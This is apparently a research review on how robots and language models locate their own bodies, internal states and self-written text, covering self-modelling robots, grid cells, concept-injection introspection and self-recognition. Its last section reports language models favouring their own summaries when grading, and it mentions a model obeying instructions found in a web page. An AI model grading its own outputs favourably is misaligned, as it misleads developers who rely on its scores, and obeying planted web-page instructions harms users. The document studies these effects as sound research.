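An algorithm that learns one fixed response to each picture cannot play such a game well, because the same arrangement of squares may call for "left" when the player controls one square and "up" when it controls another. To tell these cases apart, the program has to relate what it sees to the commands it has just given, so it needs some memory of both. A network with such a memory could in principle learn the whole procedure through reward alone. However, reward arrives only at the goal, so it gives little guidance about the first few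 presses, which are useful mainly for showing which square the player controls.

A game-playing program can be given a module that locates the figure it controls. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added a module that predicts which action the program took between two successive frames of a game. The module divides the picture into a grid and learns how much attention to give each cell. The cells that help it predict the action are mostly those where the controlled figure moved, so it learns to attend to that figure. The program has a record of its own actions, so the module can be trained without anyone labelling the figure. The program then received a bonus for moving the figure to new places, and scored over 11,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an earlier, otherwise successful program had scored nothing.

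The figure's location was therefore emergent in the sense that no labels specified it, though the designers had supplied a training target that the module could hardly meet without finding the figure. As the four-figure example suggests, the method is weaker when the program comes to take the same action nearly every time, because the module can then predict that action without locating the figure.

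Other researchers build the search for oneself into planning. In the standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot see everything, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent assigns probabilities to hidden states and picks actions that do well on average. The hidden states can include which figure is the agent's, but the model treats this like any other unknown. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* adds a step before planning, in which the agent chooses a description of the problem, including which thing in it the agent is. In two sets of games, this model reproduced features of human play that other models missed, especially the difficulty people have searching through possible descriptions of a problem. In *The computational self*, the philosopher L.A. Paul compares the search for oneself to what she calls "the avatar problem" in video games, and proposes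 that people solve both in much the same way.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a broader version of the task for newer agents. Its turn-based games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to discover what its inputs do. According to *Twin* (2026), one strong model scored 7.8 per cent when it played directly and 61.1 per cent inside an ordinary coding harness, which is software that gives a model tools and manages its memory. The failures in the 2023 games are therefore a poor guide to what newer agents can do with unfamiliar controls.

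These scores still don't separately measure how well an agent finds its own body. FT09, a game described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), has no body for the player to find. The player has to learn what its inputs change and work out from small patterns which tiles should share a colour. A direct test would give current agents the four red squares and count how many moves they needed to identify the one they control.

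### Robots that model their own bodies

To plan a movement, a robot has to predict where its limbs will go, so it needs a model of its own body, called a self-model. Engineers usually write this model by hand, using drawings that give the length of each part and the position of each joint. Since the early 2000s, Hod Lipson and his colleagues have tried to have robots learn the model instead, so that a robot can update it if its body is damaged.

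In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson worked with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. They gave it a list of its parts, a physics simulator, and joint and tilt sensors, but no information about how the parts fitted together. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then looked for arrangements of the parts that tilted the same way in simulation. It usually found several, so the robot next made the movement for which their predicted tilts differed most. After 16 movements, the robot used the best arrangement as a model of its body to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the sensor readings stopped matching the model. The search then found a model with a shorter leg, and the robot used it to plan a new gait.

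Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson did without the parts list and the simulator in *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines* (2019). Their four-jointed robot arm moved along about 1,000 random paths of 100 points each. A neural network, the arm's self-model, learned from these data to predict where a command would take the gripper, and after up to 35 hours of training it was accurate to about four centimetres. When picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere, the arm succeeded every time if it could correct its position as it moved, but only 44 per cent of the time if it relied on the self-model alone. When the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one, the self-model's predictions began to fail, but after some further training the arm could do the task almost as well as before.

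This network predicted only the position of the gripper, so the robot could not use it to check whether its elbow would hit a table. In *Fully Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2022), Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues placed an arm inside a ring of five cameras and let it move for roughly three hours. Their network predicts whether the body will occupy a given point in space for a given set of joint angles. The robot can use it to reach for a target while keeping its whole body away from an obstacle. If the arm is damaged, the mismatch between the predictions and the camera images shows where, and new images can correct the model. The researchers supplied the joint angles and the camera positions. They also arranged for the body in view to be the robot's, so it did not have to work out which body was its own.

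*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson, 2025) describes a robot that learned its shape and how its joints move it, without a description of either, from brief recordings by a single ordinary camera. The system predicts the robot's silhouette for a set of motor commands, compares it with the silhouette in the video, and adjusts its three-dimensional model until the two agree. The robot could also detect damage and adapt its model. But a silhouette already separates the robot from its background, so in this method too, someone or something must find the body before the learning begins.

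Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues came closest to combining the search with the model in *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks* (2025). For each point *x* that a camera sees, their network estimates a table of numbers *J*(*x*), called a Jacobian, which relates a small change in the motor commands, Δ*u*, to the movement of that point:

Δ*x* = *J*(*x*) · Δ*u*.

If a command turns a finger joint by 0.1 radians and the fingertip, five centimetres away, moves five millimetres, the fingertip's entry for that joint and direction of movement is 50 millimetres per radian. No command moves a point on the wall, so its entries are all zero. The robot's body is, in effect, the set of points with at least one nonzero entry. This is the procedure from the four-figure game, applied to every visible point at once and using amounts of movement instead of matches.

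Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each robot on two to three hours of random movements, filmed by 12 cameras. After training, each robot could be controlled with a single camera. The method worked on a rigid arm and hand, and also on soft, air-driven and flexible machines, whose shapes are hard to describe with joint angles and which often lack sensors. The researchers tested robustness less severely than in Lipson's work. They added weights to a flexible platform, and the controller could still steer it by using the camera image to correct its errors.

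### The dispute over self-awareness

Lipson has called self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness. In Columbia Engineering's *Robot that can perceive its body has self-awareness, claim researchers* (2022), he describes a long effort to get machines to understand what they are and think about themselves. Chen says people take awareness of their position in space for granted. According to the article, other researchers are sceptical.

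The argument for calling the robot self-aware is that it has a model of its own body, uses it to simulate movements before making them, and revises it after damage. Animals probably need something similar, and if self-awareness comes in degrees, such a model is a plausible place to start.

But little in the model makes it a model of *self*. The 2022 network would predict the shape of an identical arm across the room just as well if it received that arm's joint angles. It describes a particular robot because its inputs come from that robot's joints and its plans go to that robot's motors. This connection is enough for control, as explained in the previous section. The model contains nothing about the computer that runs it, the robot's task or makers, or the fact that the robot is a robot. The experiments give no reason to think that a system with a model of its body also has these other kinds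 of knowledge, although the term "self-awareness" suggests that it does.

A language model placed in a robot begins with a great deal of knowledge about robots but none about the body it is in. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the sensors of a wheeled robot and repeatedly asked the model what kind of thing it was, how large it was and how it moved. It first answered that it was a "static sensing unit". Later in the three-and-a-half-minute drive, it described itself as a mobile indoor robot. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 5, and those about identity averaged 3.27. Without the camera, that average fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as a hovering drone. When the researchers removed its record of earlier answers,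 its scores swung between 0 and 5.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present this as a step towards an artificial self. A simpler reading is that the model inferred what sort of machine produces such data, as it might have done for a recording from someone else's robot. A separate navigation program drove the robot, so the model could not try a movement to see what would happen. Its estimates of the robot's size were wrong by 41 to 56 per cent, but they were scored 3.14 out of 5 because the grader judged whether they were plausible.

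A mirror test comes closer to the problem of picking oneself out. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, steered a body through a simulated room. The model could not see its body's colour directly, so it had to find an unlabelled mirror, learn the colour from its reflection and go to the cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in about 90 per cent of episodes, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71 per cent and Ministral 3 14B in 10 per cent, give or take 7 to 10 percentage points. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every episode but chose correctly in only 57 per cent.

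The models' statements about themselves were a poor guide to what they had seen. In 62 per cent of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its body before any mirror came into view, although it usually went on to choose correctly. Weaker models often mistook their reflection for another agent. A harder version of the task includes up to six other agents, some of which may share the model's colour, so the model has to find the reflection that moves when it moves. *MirrorBench* (2026) instead varies how much help the model gets, across four levels from guided looking to recognising itself without being told about the mirror. This is a useful control because a mirror test is meant to measure whether a model can recognise its reflection, and a prompt such as "you are looking at your reflection" gives it the answer.

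### Grid cells and the question of emergence

Locating one's body also includes knowing its position in a room. An animal can track its position in the dark by path integration, which means adding up its own movements from a known starting point. The new position is *x* + *v* · Δ*t*, where *x* is the old position, *v* the velocity and Δ*t* the time elapsed. Rats' brains contain place cells, each active mainly when the rat is in a certain spot, and grid cells, each active at many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

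In *Vector-Based Navigation Using Grid-Like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network on path integration. The network received the speed and turns of a simulated rat and learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the units in one of its layers developed lattice-like patterns of activity that nobody had specified. An agent that used this network could find goals in virtual mazes and take newly opened shortcuts.

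The designers supplied self-location as a training target, since the activity of the place cells encodes where the rat is. The lattice was not part of that target and did emerge in training, but only with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Many readers nonetheless took the result as evidence that a system that has to track its own position will develop grid cells by itself.

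In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested what else the result depended on. They trained networks with many different settings and found that most learned to track position well but few developed lattices. For instance, a network that had to output plain coordinates tracked its position without them. Lattices appeared reliably only when the simulated place cells had particular properties, such as a zone of reduced activity around each cell's preferred spot and a response width within a narrow range. Real place cells do not clearly have these properties. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had in effect built in the result by their choice of targets.

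Any spatial pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. The zone of reduced activity around the target's peak matters because it leaves the target with mostly waves of about one length, and a network that has to reproduce the target with limited resources learns those waves first. If the units' activity also cannot go below zero, the network tends to combine three such waves at angles of 60 degrees, which add up to a triangular lattice.

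Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed this theory, defended it in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Do Not Appear in Trained Path Integrators* (2022). They argued that the negative results came from settings in which the theory predicts no lattice, and that knowing in advance which settings produce one makes the models more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that those settings do not follow from the task of tracking one's position. The two sides largely agree about which networks develop lattices, but disagree about whether the necessary settings are reasonable assumptions about the brain or were chosen because they give the desired pattern.

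Another 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, removed the place-cell targets. The network had to produce distinct codes for different positions, and the same code for each position whatever route it took there. It developed lattices of several sizes, as real brains do. This answers the objection about place cells, but the researchers chose these requirements with the properties of grid cells in mind.

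Design choices can also affect whether an agent relates places to itself or to a map. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* describes an agent that could move relative to its own body, such as by turning left, or relative to the room. It mostly used room-based moves to reach a fixed location among landmarks and body-based moves to aim at a target.

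## What a language model can report about its own internal parts

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the next layer takes these as its input. The later layers therefore have some information about what the earlier ones did, but ordinary training doesn't directly teach the model to put this information into words. Pretraining uses the activations to calculate how to adjust the network, but they never appear as text for the model to predict. A paper in the training data may describe how many parts a certain model has, but no document records which parts handled the word "cat" in the model's current conversation.

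Robots get information about their own parts from joint sensors. Geiping gave language models a rough equivalent by measuring their computation and training them to report the measurements. This is called proprioception, after the bodily sense, to distinguish it from introspection on thoughts or feelings, since anyone with access to the computation can check the models' answers.

### Routing, probabilities and the logit lens

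Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. One of Geiping's questions is which expert the router in layer 17 scored highest for the token "cat". The answer is a number that means nothing outside the model, and a reader of the conversation could not see it.

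Other questions are about next-token probabilities. After each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability, but the text shows only the one that came next. A typical question is what the model's strongest prediction after "cat" was, apart from the token that actually followed. Another asks for the entropy of the prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

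Two equally likely continuations give an entropy of one bit, and four give two bits.

The third group of questions uses the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional prediction partway through its layers. A model normally converts activations into next-token probabilities only after the last layer. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the same conversion after an earlier layer. One question is which token would have been third most likely after "cat" if the model had stopped at layer 17. This is harder to answer because the model never does this conversion at layer 17 itself.

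Geiping counts a trained report about a model's own state as proprioception if:

1. the state exists whether or not the model reports it, and an observer with full access to the computation can verify it;
2. the state is internal, so nobody can read it directly from the model's text, though someone might infer it with enough computation;
3. natural changes in the state change the report, even if the visible text stays the same.

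### Training on live measurements

Measuring a model once and training it on the answers teaches it to ignore its own state, because training changes the network and the answers become outdated. Suppose expert 9 handled "cat" at layer 17 when the researcher measured the model, but after some training expert 21 handles it. The label is still "9", so the model can match it only by learning which answers usually go with which words.

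Geiping therefore took every label from the current forward pass, the same run through the network that the training step scored. This mattered because the correct answers to most kinds of question changed considerably during training. Where an answer had changed, the finished models mostly gave the new one.

The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning on about 1.25 million ordinary prompts, each followed by a question and answer from a fixed template. The system read the true value from the network as it processed the text, then trained the model to produce it. The system kept a running table of the most common answer for each token and question. When the table's answer was correct, the example got a tenth of the usual weight, which pushed the model to learn the less predictable cases.

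After this stage the model could complete a template but could not handle free conversation, so in the second stage it generated its own training conversations. It replied to an ordinary prompt, received a question about a token in the prompt or the reply, and answered in its own words. Training corrected only the reported value, and the updated model then generated the next conversations.

### How accurate the reports were

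Geiping worked mostly on LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts in each mixture layer. He trained a separate version for each of the three groups of questions, and the table gives their accuracy in free conversation after both stages. Random guessing is a weak baseline because a router often sends the same token to the same expert, so the lookup column gives the score for always choosing the most common training answer for that token and question.

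| Question about a given token | Chance (%) | Lookup (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing** | | | |
| Top-ranked expert | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
| Expert at a given lower rank | 3.1 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Nearest other word with the same top expert | <0.01 | 19.8 | 35.7 |
| **Next-token probabilities** | | | |
| Token at a given rank | <0.01 | 9.1 | 38.2 |
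| Strongest prediction that did not follow | <0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Entropy | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| **Logit lens** | | | |
| Token at a given rank | <0.01 | 2.3 | 13.9 |
| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Entropy | 5.6 | 18.8 | 24.5 |
| Layer at which the top prediction settled | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

A version trained only to name the top expert was right 70.5 per cent of the time. It was also right on 62.5 per cent of the questions that the lookup table got wrong, so it had learned much more than which expert usually handles which word.

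Geiping calls the training broadly successful. The model clearly learned to report the top expert, the entropy and the strongest unused prediction, but it did not learn to report routing share. Two of the logit-lens scores are fairly high but less than two points above the lookup table's, so most of that accuracy comes from answers that were easy to predict.

The method also worked to some degree on OLMoE and GLM-4.7-Flash, which have 64 experts per layer, and on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256. A random guess about Qwen's top expert would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time. Geiping describes the reports of even such models, after training, as "somewhat" accurate. Having more experts did not consistently make the task harder. The model families differed widely in how well they reported the routing of tokens in their own replies.

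The trained model did worse on near-ties between experts, failing a direct, natural test of the third criterion. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on whether the machine is processing one conversation or a batch. When two experts have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, even though the text is identical. The model usually named one of the two experts, but when single and batched processing gave different results, it was effectively guessing which one had ranked first.

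Geiping also forced tokens to different experts, which did not happen in training. Versions that had completed both stages still answered well above chance, except when the replacement for the top expert was picked at random. One explanation is that the reports depend more on the activations the router uses to choose an expert than on any trace of which expert ran. A random replacement cannot be inferred from those activations.

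The training changed the model's other behaviour only slightly. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, it made fewer claims that would fit only a being with a body, did slightly better on introspective questions about hypothetical sentences, and may have become a little more aware of evaluation. Its honesty and harmfulness stayed broadly the same. It mostly kept its general ability, though the version trained on all 12 questions fell from 87.8 to 79.8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. Linear probes worked about as well as before, so learning to report its internal states did not make the network easier for outsiders to read.

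### Noticing an injected concept

Geiping's models had to be taught what to report, whereas *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked for introspection that Anthropic's Claude models had not been trained to perform. Models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them whatever is happening inside the network. To distinguish introspection from imitation, Lindsey put a known state into the network and checked whether the model reported it.

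To find the activations that represent "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers *v*. Adding it to the activations *h* at some layer gives

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. A prompt told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed a detection before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have noticed itself talking about bread and worked out the rest.

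Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", which counts against a general bias towards agreement.

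Most injections still failed. The model didn't notice weak ones, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. After an injection of "ocean", it once responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also depended on the prompt to suggest what might be wrong. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

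In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while each model read an unrelated sentence. At rates well above chance, all the models could both name a word related to the concept when asked what they were thinking about and copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. The injection had therefore not simply replaced the text they were reading.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires a model's report of an internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state, through a path that doesn't include the model's visible output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

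### The training stage that produces it

The base models Lindsey tested often reported injections that had not happened, and none was more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how the ability to detect injections changed during the training of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage.

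The base model and the copy made after supervised fine-tuning both raised many false alarms. The fine-tuned copy reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. The copy made after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was the first that could tell the difference. Its false alarm rate fell to about zero, and its detection rate was 9.8 points above that.

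Macar and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned copy in several ways to find out what made the difference. DPO on 5,000 pairs gave a margin of 14.4 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone gave −13.5. Shuffling which answer in each pair was preferred removed nearly all of the benefit, and reversing the preferences gave −21.8. The ability therefore seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers. The subject of the answers mattered much less, since training on any single category of the data produced some ability.

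Macar and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma3-27B. Its late layers contain components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many weak signals in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. To test this causally, they reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The main gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds much of this mechanism rather than merely revealing it.

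Post-training also makes models less likely to report what they detect. Removing the internal direction responsible for refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between detection and report in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, yet the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to an internal state.

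### What the model detects

To answer Lindsey's question correctly, a model must report that a concept was injected and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models have internal access only to the fact that an injection occurred. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses and Llama in 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

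The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while correct ones often came later, after as many as 43 words on average. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt left detection almost unchanged, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at middle and late layers. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection later pushes it to name the concept.

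Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report contrary evidence. They stopped their injections before the model answered, but its choices among nine concepts still carried 0.61 bits of information about which one they had injected, and 1.05 bits with the helpful prompt. Perfect identification would require log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lingering effect of the injection could make the right word more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Neither result rules out that models sometimes have partial access to the content.

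Even a model's claim to have detected an injected concept may be less specific than it sounds. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and asked it whether a *different* model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did when asked about itself. At one setting, it also said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. At the layers where the comparison was most favourable, it still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims. They first took this difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal states, but lost confidence in that reading when longer prompts about Qwen itself reduced its detection rate to about the level for another model.

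Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, investigated a similar worry by using prompts to push models towards a concept without directly altering their activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Their reports seem to depend on how unusual their internal state is, whatever the cause. A model can therefore report something about its internal state without knowing that someone has altered its activations.

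### Whether an outside observer could do as well

A more general objection is that a correct self-report may not require privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that is available only to the model. The model does not need such access if another system could give the same answer from the model's text and past behaviour.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues ran the two-model comparison described in the opening section, training both models on the same facts about how the first behaves. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. According to Lindsey, Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that models generally predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage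 in predicting themselves.

Later results support both sides. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), several models learned to describe which inputs activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model graded the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers aligned its activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues see this as privileged access. But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Song and colleagues would expect this, since models with nearly the same internal representations did just as well as the model itself.

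*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied Binder's test to predictions about how a model's answers would change if the prompt were different. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained to predict these changes in their own answers and in the other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the changes as well as the model itself did. Training greatly improved the predictions, but the improvement came from evidence that either model could use.

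An even simpler outsider can sometimes match the model. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama's activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label more. They concluded from its good performance that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial encodings of the words, before any layer had processed them, and the classifiers did as well as the model or better. Geiping's lookup table is a weak outsider of this kind. A second language model trained on the same routing labels would be a stronger comparison.

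Concept injection avoids much of this problem because the text before the answer is the same in injected and control trials. If half the trials contain an injection, an observer who sees only that text can only guess, and will be right half the time. A model that detects a fifth of the injections and raises no false alarms will be right 60 per cent of the time, and the extra 10 percentage points must come from information inside the network.

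A correct report does not establish that the model monitors itself, because an intervention can sometimes produce the report without acting through the state it describes. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing. They regard detection of injections as the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the idea of having received an injection. The experiments on Gemma's gates support this view by showing several steps between the injection and the answer. Singh and colleagues still want evidence that the model represents its internal state as its own. A simple program could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers exceeded a threshold, without any such representation.

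### What appears untrained and what has to be taught

Some access to internal states arises without training aimed at it. Besides detecting some injections, recent models can make limited use of their own confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this through models' choices rather than their self-descriptions. He found growing evidence that leading models released since early 2024 could act on how likely they were to answer correctly and on what answer they would give. These abilities were coarse and depended on context.

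OLMo's preference data did not reward detecting injections, so this ability emerged without being a training target. It still depended on preference training, and it works best when the prompt introduces the idea of an injected thought. Training models directly to detect injections is much more effective. Macar and colleagues cite a study in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not trained on, with no false alarms.

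So far, models have had to be trained to give exact reports about particular parts of themselves. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.1 on Li and colleagues' feature descriptions before such training, even when the researchers kept the best of five attempts, and 76.2 afterward. No experiment here found a model that could name its experts or read its own middle layers before being trained on the answers.

Teaching a model to make one kind of report did not reliably teach it to make another. After Geiping's training on next-token probabilities, the small LFM model reported an injected thought in 20.6 per cent of trials with an injection, up from zero, but also in 34.9 per cent of trials without one.

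## How a language model tells its own words from other text

A language model acts by producing text one token at a time. A separate program picks each token from the network's predictions, and the network then reads that token along with all the text before it. That text may also include a user's messages, hidden instructions from the company, web pages and the results of commands. Knowing which of these words are its own is the model's nearest equivalent to a robot's knowing which moving thing in its camera image is its arm. A model that confuses these sources may obey an instruction in a web page as if its user had given it.

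An animal's nervous system helps it tell the sensations it causes from those caused by outside events. When the animal moves, its brain sends its sensory systems a copy of the command or a prediction of the sensations the movement should cause. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes how this signal, known as corollary discharge or efference copy, lets the brain cancel predicted sensations and so pay more attention to outside events. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a singing cricket, which suppresses its response to its own chirps, and of people, who can't tickle themselves.

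A language model receives no separate signal marking which words it wrote. Its activations depend only on the text, so if a tester inserts exactly the words the model would have chosen, the network computes the same thing as if it had chosen them. The model has to rely on the labels that chat software puts around each message and on how well the words fit its own habits and plans. Two studies from 2026 separate these cues. Li and colleagues changed the label on the same words. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey changed who had written the words while keeping the label the same.

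### Asking a model which text it wrote

In an earlier study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article and asked which was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance, and it rarely identified any text as its own, even when it was. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90 per cent.

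Panickssery and colleagues were mainly interested in bias, because developers often use a model to grade answers from several models, including itself. The better a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also preferred whichever summary the prompt labelled as theirs, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

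Other early results were weaker. Lindsey cites work by Davidson and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition, because the models picked whichever answer seemed best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models were asked which of them had written a text, and they did about as well as chance. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, most rarely said yes. If each model wrote a tenth of the texts, always saying no would be right 90 per cent of the time, and most of the models scored lower than that.

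A model can answer such a test correctly without knowing its own style. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that their model usually wrote longer texts than people did and used length as a clue. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but could barely tell it from that of other AI models. When it judged one text at a time, it was right 52 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the set of texts, compared with 48 to 51 per cent for the base model. They concluded that the chat model had probably learned during post-training what its own writing was like.

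They also found a direction in the network's activations that controlled the answer. Pushing the activations one way along it made the model answer that it had written every text, and pushing them the other way made it answer that it had written none, regardless of the real author. When they applied the same push only to the activations for the text being judged, the model's answer about who had written it also changed.

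All these tests present the text as a document for the model to judge. *AwarenessBench* describes the task as attributing authorship from regularities in the text alone, without memory of writing it. This differs from recognizing its own words during a conversation, when the model is still writing and nobody asks who the author is.

### Confidence in text of its own

G. and Lindsey looked for signs that a model recognizes its own text without being asked about it. They measured how certain the model was about each next token while it read text from different authors, using the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is calculated here with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). A model that gives two tokens equal chances has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that gives them chances of 90 and 10 per cent has 0.33. Text the model generated itself is called on-policy, and text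 from any other source is off-policy.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. These texts differ in subject and format as well as authorship, so G. and Lindsey also collected answers to the same 20 questions from five assistant models from different developers. Each model then read all the answers, presented as the assistant's turns in conversations, and had its lowest entropy on its own. If one model's answers had just been more predictable than the rest, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on those.

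The advantage remained when all the models were told to write and read as pirates, or as scientists. For Llama, the advantage also remained when its answers appeared in the user's turn or without any chat format, although it was largest in the assistant's turn. Llama's base model showed no advantage when reading the same texts.

The effect depended on model size. Models with around 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. The gap grew with each larger size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters.

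The published copies of OLMo-3 32B from each stage of training show when the effect appears. The researchers tested each copy on text that it had generated itself:

- the base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models';
- after supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on its own text, but only in the assistant's place, and in the other two formats it was higher;
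- after DPO, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats;
- after reinforcement learning, the gap widened, mostly outside the assistant's place.

The ability to detect injected concepts, described in the previous section, appeared in a closely related OLMo model only at the DPO stage of training. The two abilities therefore emerge at different stages, even though both concern the model itself.

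Surprisingly, the first two stages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, were enough for OLMo to begin treating its own text differently. Both stages use examples that developers collected beforehand, so the model mostly reads text it did not just write. A robot learning which arm is its own has to send commands and watch the result. OLMo had no comparable practice, and nothing in its training rewarded it for treating its own text differently. In this sense the effect is emergent, although the developers did supply the assistant format and the answers that shaped the model's style.

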